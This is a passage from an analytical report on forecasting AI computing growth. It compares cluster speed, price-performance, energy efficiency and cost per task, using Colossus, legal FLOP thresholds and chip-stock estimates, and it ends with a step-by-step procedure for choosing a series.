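| Facility power, megawatts | 300 | 950 | about 1,320 |
| Hardware cost, billion dollars | 7 | 20 | about 23–26 |

The cost estimate starts from Epoch AI's capital cost of $35.8 billion, which presumably includes buildings, and subtracts $10 billion per gigawatt for them.

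Colossus 2 is ahead of the trend on every line, but mostly by 10% to 30%. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so estimation error could easily explain these gaps. The larger gap in facility power comes mainly from assuming different overheads for the two machines. If Colossus had the same 40% overhead as Colossus 2, the gap would shrink to 9%.

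New Carlisle's IT power, 1,037 megawatts, is about 20% above the trend. From Colossus to New Carlisle, power doubled about every ten and a half months, slightly faster than Pilz and colleagues assumed.

Colossus 2 may not count as one machine under their definition, which requires a contiguous campus. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) describes it as a group of separate sites on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi border. The conclusion doesn't depend on Colossus 2, because OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is also above the trend, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count.

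ServerNews reports that Elon Musk expects Colossus 2 to hold about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of the year. That would be about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, close to what Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2028. Musk's forecast calls for caution because he previously announced a gigawatt of capacity there when satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts. Epoch AI projects 1.8 million H100-equivalents for early 2027.

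The sites now under construction would keep the largest machine on the projected path until 2028. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects growth to return to the faster trend, with a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaching 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts for the whole facility. Pilz and colleagues projected 2 gigawatts for June 2028.

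The projection is hardest to meet in its last two years, when the largest site would have to grow from about 3 gigawatts to 9. None of the planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking comes close to 9 gigawatts. The projection could still hold, because the largest sites have taken no more than about two years to build and the required growth, about 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year, is slower than recent growth. But it rests on the unstated assumption that a 9-gigawatt site takes no longer to arrange than a 300-megawatt one.

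Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* questions that assumption. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year between the decision to build and the start of operation. If the trend simply continued, a company like OpenAI would have a cluster worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Allowing for the longer lead times moves that date back by roughly five years. The estimate covers a company's total computing, not its largest site. If the same holds for single sites, the machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2030 would arrive at least a year late, since it needs 30 times the power of Colossus and 100 times its speed.

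## Which measure suits which forecasting question

Forecasters usually have specific questions about computing progress, such as whether a power grid can carry the data centres of 2030 or when a university could afford to train a language model. The table pairs common questions with the series that suits each.

| Question | Series to use | Why the other measures mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the largest training run of a given year be? | Speed of the largest AI cluster, running time and spending | Computing per dollar and per joule grow 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, but the largest runs grow 4- to 5-fold because budgets and running times grow too |
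| When can many more buyers afford a run of fixed size? | Price-performance, at the price those buyers pay | The largest machine reflects the richest buyers, and electricity is a small part of the cost |
| How fast does a legal compute threshold age? | Price-performance for who can reach it, growth of the largest runs for how far the leaders have passed it | Energy efficiency has little effect on either |
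| How much electricity will AI use? | Energy efficiency and the amount of computing done | The largest machine is one site, and a seller can cut prices without changing power use |
| How much AI computing does the world have? | Chip production and sales | A record machine is a small part of the total, and a ratio per dollar or joule gives no total |
| How fast will scientific simulations run? | FP64 results, such as HPL and HPCG scores | AI chips can improve per dollar and per joule in FP8 while their FP64 speed falls |
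| How long will a laptop or phone run on its battery? | Typical-use efficiency | Peak efficiency ignores idle power, and speed and price have no direct bearing on battery life |
| What will a completed AI task cost? | Spending needed to reach a fixed score | Hardware measures leave out software and the computing each task uses |

### The largest training run

The size of a training run depends on how long the cluster works as well as on its speed:

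FLOP in the run = peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × seconds

If Colossus ran at 40% of its peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it would do 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the largest company clusters grew about 3.0-fold a year, counting each chip in its fastest AI format. They cite estimates that running times grew 1.4-fold a year and the computing in the largest runs 4.2-fold, which is the product of the other two. A forecaster who extrapolated only cluster speed would therefore underestimate the computing in the largest runs by a factor of 5.4 after five years.

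Running times can't keep growing at this rate, because by 2030 the largest runs would last 16 months, longer than Pilz and colleagues think is worthwhile. If running times stopped growing, clusters would have to grow 4.2-fold a year for training runs to keep growing at their current pace, which would take much more money.

The largest cluster is also a poor guide to the absolute size of a training run. Between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed, though the two grew together. That margin may have shrunk. If Grok 4 trained for 90 days at 40% of peak, it needed a peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, four-fifths of Colossus's FP16 peak.

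### Legal compute thresholds

Some AI laws apply to models whose training used more than a fixed number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds become outdated in two ways, at very different speeds.

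Training GPT-4 took about twice as much computing as the European threshold, and training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the leading developers go from the threshold to ten times the threshold in about 17 months.

Smaller developers reach a given amount of computing much more slowly, because they have to wait for it to get cheaper. An H100 at 40% of its FP16 peak does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours. At $1.70 an hour, the rent SemiAnalysis found in October 2025, that costs $12 million. If computing per dollar grows 1.3- to 1.49-fold a year, the cost falls tenfold in six to nine years.

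The cost can rise in the short term. By March 2026 the rent was $2.35 and the same run cost $16.5 million, which undid about ten months of progress at 49% a year. A regulator estimating how many companies the law would cover in 2027 would have been wrong to rely on the long-term trend in chip prices.

The operation count also depends on number format, which neither law specifies. An H100 does twice as many operations an hour in FP8 as in FP16, so a developer who trained in FP8 could pass the legal threshold at half the cost, possibly without producing a better model.

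Lawmakers chose these thresholds as a stand-in for what a model can do, but the link between computing and capability weakens as software improves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that frontier capability reaches consumer GPUs within about a year. Models small enough to run on those GPUs usually take less computing to train than the frontier models they match, so some may fall below a threshold that the older models crossed. The three hardware measures can't capture this change.

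### The world's stock of AI computing and its electricity use

A forecaster can estimate the stock of computing capacity directly from chip sales, but has to choose between the growth of the stock and the growth of new sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year.

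Extending the growth of yearly sales gives a much lower forecast for the end of the decade than extending the growth of the total stock. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of these were sold that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires a chip, the total reaches about 870 million by the end of 2029. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it reaches 2.4 billion. The stock grew so fast partly because it started small, so the lower figure is the better forecast unless sales speed up again.

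Counting chips instead of their computing power would also mislead. Epoch AI found that the number of Google TPUs Broadcom shipped rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

Even H100-equivalents may be the wrong unit for some purposes. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on how well they run trained models, accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents the world could run would have been far too low if it had used FLOP/s alone.

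Forecasting electricity demand requires both the amount of computing and computing per joule. If AI hardware does 40% more computing per joule each year and the amount of computing stays the same, electricity use falls 29% a year. If the amount of computing grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use rises about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025 despite such efficiency gains.

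### Colossus to June 2030, three ways

Suppose three forecasters start from Colossus in March 2025, with 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP16, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts, and each wants the speed of a machine in June 2030. One extrapolates speed, one assumes that the builder can spend at most $50 billion on hardware, and one assumes that it can get at most 3 gigawatts. The period is 5.25 years:

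- Speed alone: 2.0 × 10²⁰ × 2.5^5.25 = 2.5 × 10²² FLOP/s
- $50 billion: (2.0 × 10²⁰ / $7 billion) × 1.3^5.25 × $50 billion = 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s
- 3 gigawatts: (2.0 × 10²⁰ / 0.3 GW) × 1.34^5.25 × 3 GW = 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The first result is a little above the published 2 × 10²², which covers five years of growth and not the last three months.

The next table varies the rates. For speed and power, it uses the central estimates of Pilz and colleagues and the ends of their 90% intervals. For computing per dollar, it uses the 1.3 implied by their speed and cost figures, the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured on chips sold, and the 1.40 from the same series in FP8.

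| Assumption | Growth per year | FP16 FLOP/s in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on money or power | ×2.4 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| No limit on money or power | ×2.5 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| No limit on money or power | ×2.7 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| $50 billion of hardware | ×1.3 | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| $50 billion of hardware | ×1.40 | 8.4 × 10²¹ |
| $50 billion of hardware | ×1.49 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 3 gigawatts | ×1.25 | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
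| 3 gigawatts | ×1.34 | 9.3 × 10²¹ |
| 3 gigawatts | ×1.43 | 1.3 × 10²² |

The forecast from speed is more than four times the forecast from money because it assumes a machine with about $200 billion of hardware.

With caps on both money and power, and the central rate for power, money is the limit if computing per dollar grows less than 43% a year, and power is if it grows faster. Published estimates fall on both sides of 43%, so we can't tell from them which would be the limit.

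Cost per gigawatt helps to choose between the two growth rates for computing per dollar, 1.49 and 1.3 times a year. Colossus's hardware cost about $23 billion per gigawatt. If computing per watt grows 1.34 times a year, the higher rate would cut that to about $13 billion by 2030, while the lower rate would raise it to $27 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026, or roughly $28 billion without the building. Hardware has therefore been getting more expensive per gigawatt, which favours the lower rate. The evidence is fairly weak, because Pilz and colleagues' cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

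If the estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt is about right, 3 gigawatts would cost $114 billion at 2026 prices, so a company with $50 billion would run out of money long before it could use all that power.

### The price of a completed AI task

None of these forecasts would tell a company what it will pay in 2030 to have an AI system fix a fault in its software. That price depends on several things besides hardware:

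cost per completed task = (FLOP per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success) / FLOP per dollar

Price-performance is only the denominator. Better software can lower all three terms in the numerator, and harder reasoning or a larger model can raise them.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the total cost of running a benchmark has changed. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the token price at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. After dropping every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the price of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and programming. The programming figure is the least certain because it rests on 21 prices for 19 models. With all models included, the falls were smaller by almost a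 factor of two.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of software from the prices of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the improvement in hardware prices, the researchers attributed a gain of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. If hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, it accounted for only 15% to 21% of the total fall in price on a logarithmic scale. A forecast based on computing per dollar would have missed most of that fall.

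By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. Higher spending was associated with about half of the measured progress on the science benchmark, but with much less of it in mathematics and programming. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task AI systems could complete grew just as fast with their spending capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a human would cost. Progress seems to depend more on spending for some kinds of task than for others.

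Token counts alone are also a poor guide to cost. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much.

Estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling still differ widely. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that it was falling 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that the posted price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu rated each model's capability from its benchmark scores. Dropping six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data lowered the central estimate to 29%.

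Epoch AI's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, including changes in how many tokens a model uses. Zhu's estimate covers per-token prices of all the models on sale and starts later. Epoch AI's focus on the cheapest models explains only part of the gap between the two estimates, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell 37% a year among models of above-median capability and 57% among the top quarter. The different periods and changes in tokens per task probably explain the rest.

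Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which is not enough to tell how token use had changed. The paper's November revision withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version.

Zhu's per-token result is a reason for caution when extrapolating these falls. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable new models arrived. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Buyers who kept the same model saw its posted price drop only about 7% a year.

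The software around a model can also outweigh years of hardware progress. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared what AI agents that work with data cost at October 2026 list prices. A basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a model from the GLM family, a 150-fold difference. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. Computing per dollar, growing at 49% a year, takes three and a half years to make up for a fourfold increase in cost.

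A chip's FP4 efficiency can also be a misleading guide to energy per task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model on a database query that summarised sales. The 4-bit version used less energy per token but more per completed query. The comparison covered only one query, with ten completions in each format, so it can't show how common this is.

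A better series for these questions holds the result fixed and tracks the spending needed to reach it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes one such measure, the lowest spending at which a system reaches a chosen score. The measure is undefined for a system that can't reach the score at any price, so it can't be used to forecast when AI will first manage a task. A computing shortage can also interrupt the trend. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise the price of the best models while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones.

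### A procedure for choosing

1. Name the scarce resource, which may be money, power or the supply of chips. If it is unclear which is scarce, make a forecast from each and take the smallest.
2. Name the buyer. Google pays what its TPUs cost to procure, most companies pay Nvidia's margin, and a university usually pays rent.
3. Name the number format that the job needs. Microsoft's Eagle is only about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, but almost seven times as fast in FP8.
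4. Check the sample. It should include machines like the one in question, and its growth rate should not depend on a gain that can't happen again.
5. Pick the series that fits all four, and use its lowest and highest credible growth rates.

Suppose a university wants to know when it could do a training run as large as GPT-4's, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for $5 million. Its scarce resource is money, and it would rent chips and train in FP16. The forecast should use rents from actual deals, which EconoTimes put at $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October 2026. At 40% of peak performance, the run takes 14.7 million chip-hours and costs $40 million, so the price has to fall to an eighth of that. If rents per unit of computing follow chip prices, this would happen in early 2032 with computing per dollar growing 49% a year, or in late 2034 with 30% growth. Training in FP8 would halve the cost and bring the dates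 forward to 2030 and 2032.

If the university only wants a model as good as GPT-4, it will probably get one much sooner, because better algorithms have reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.
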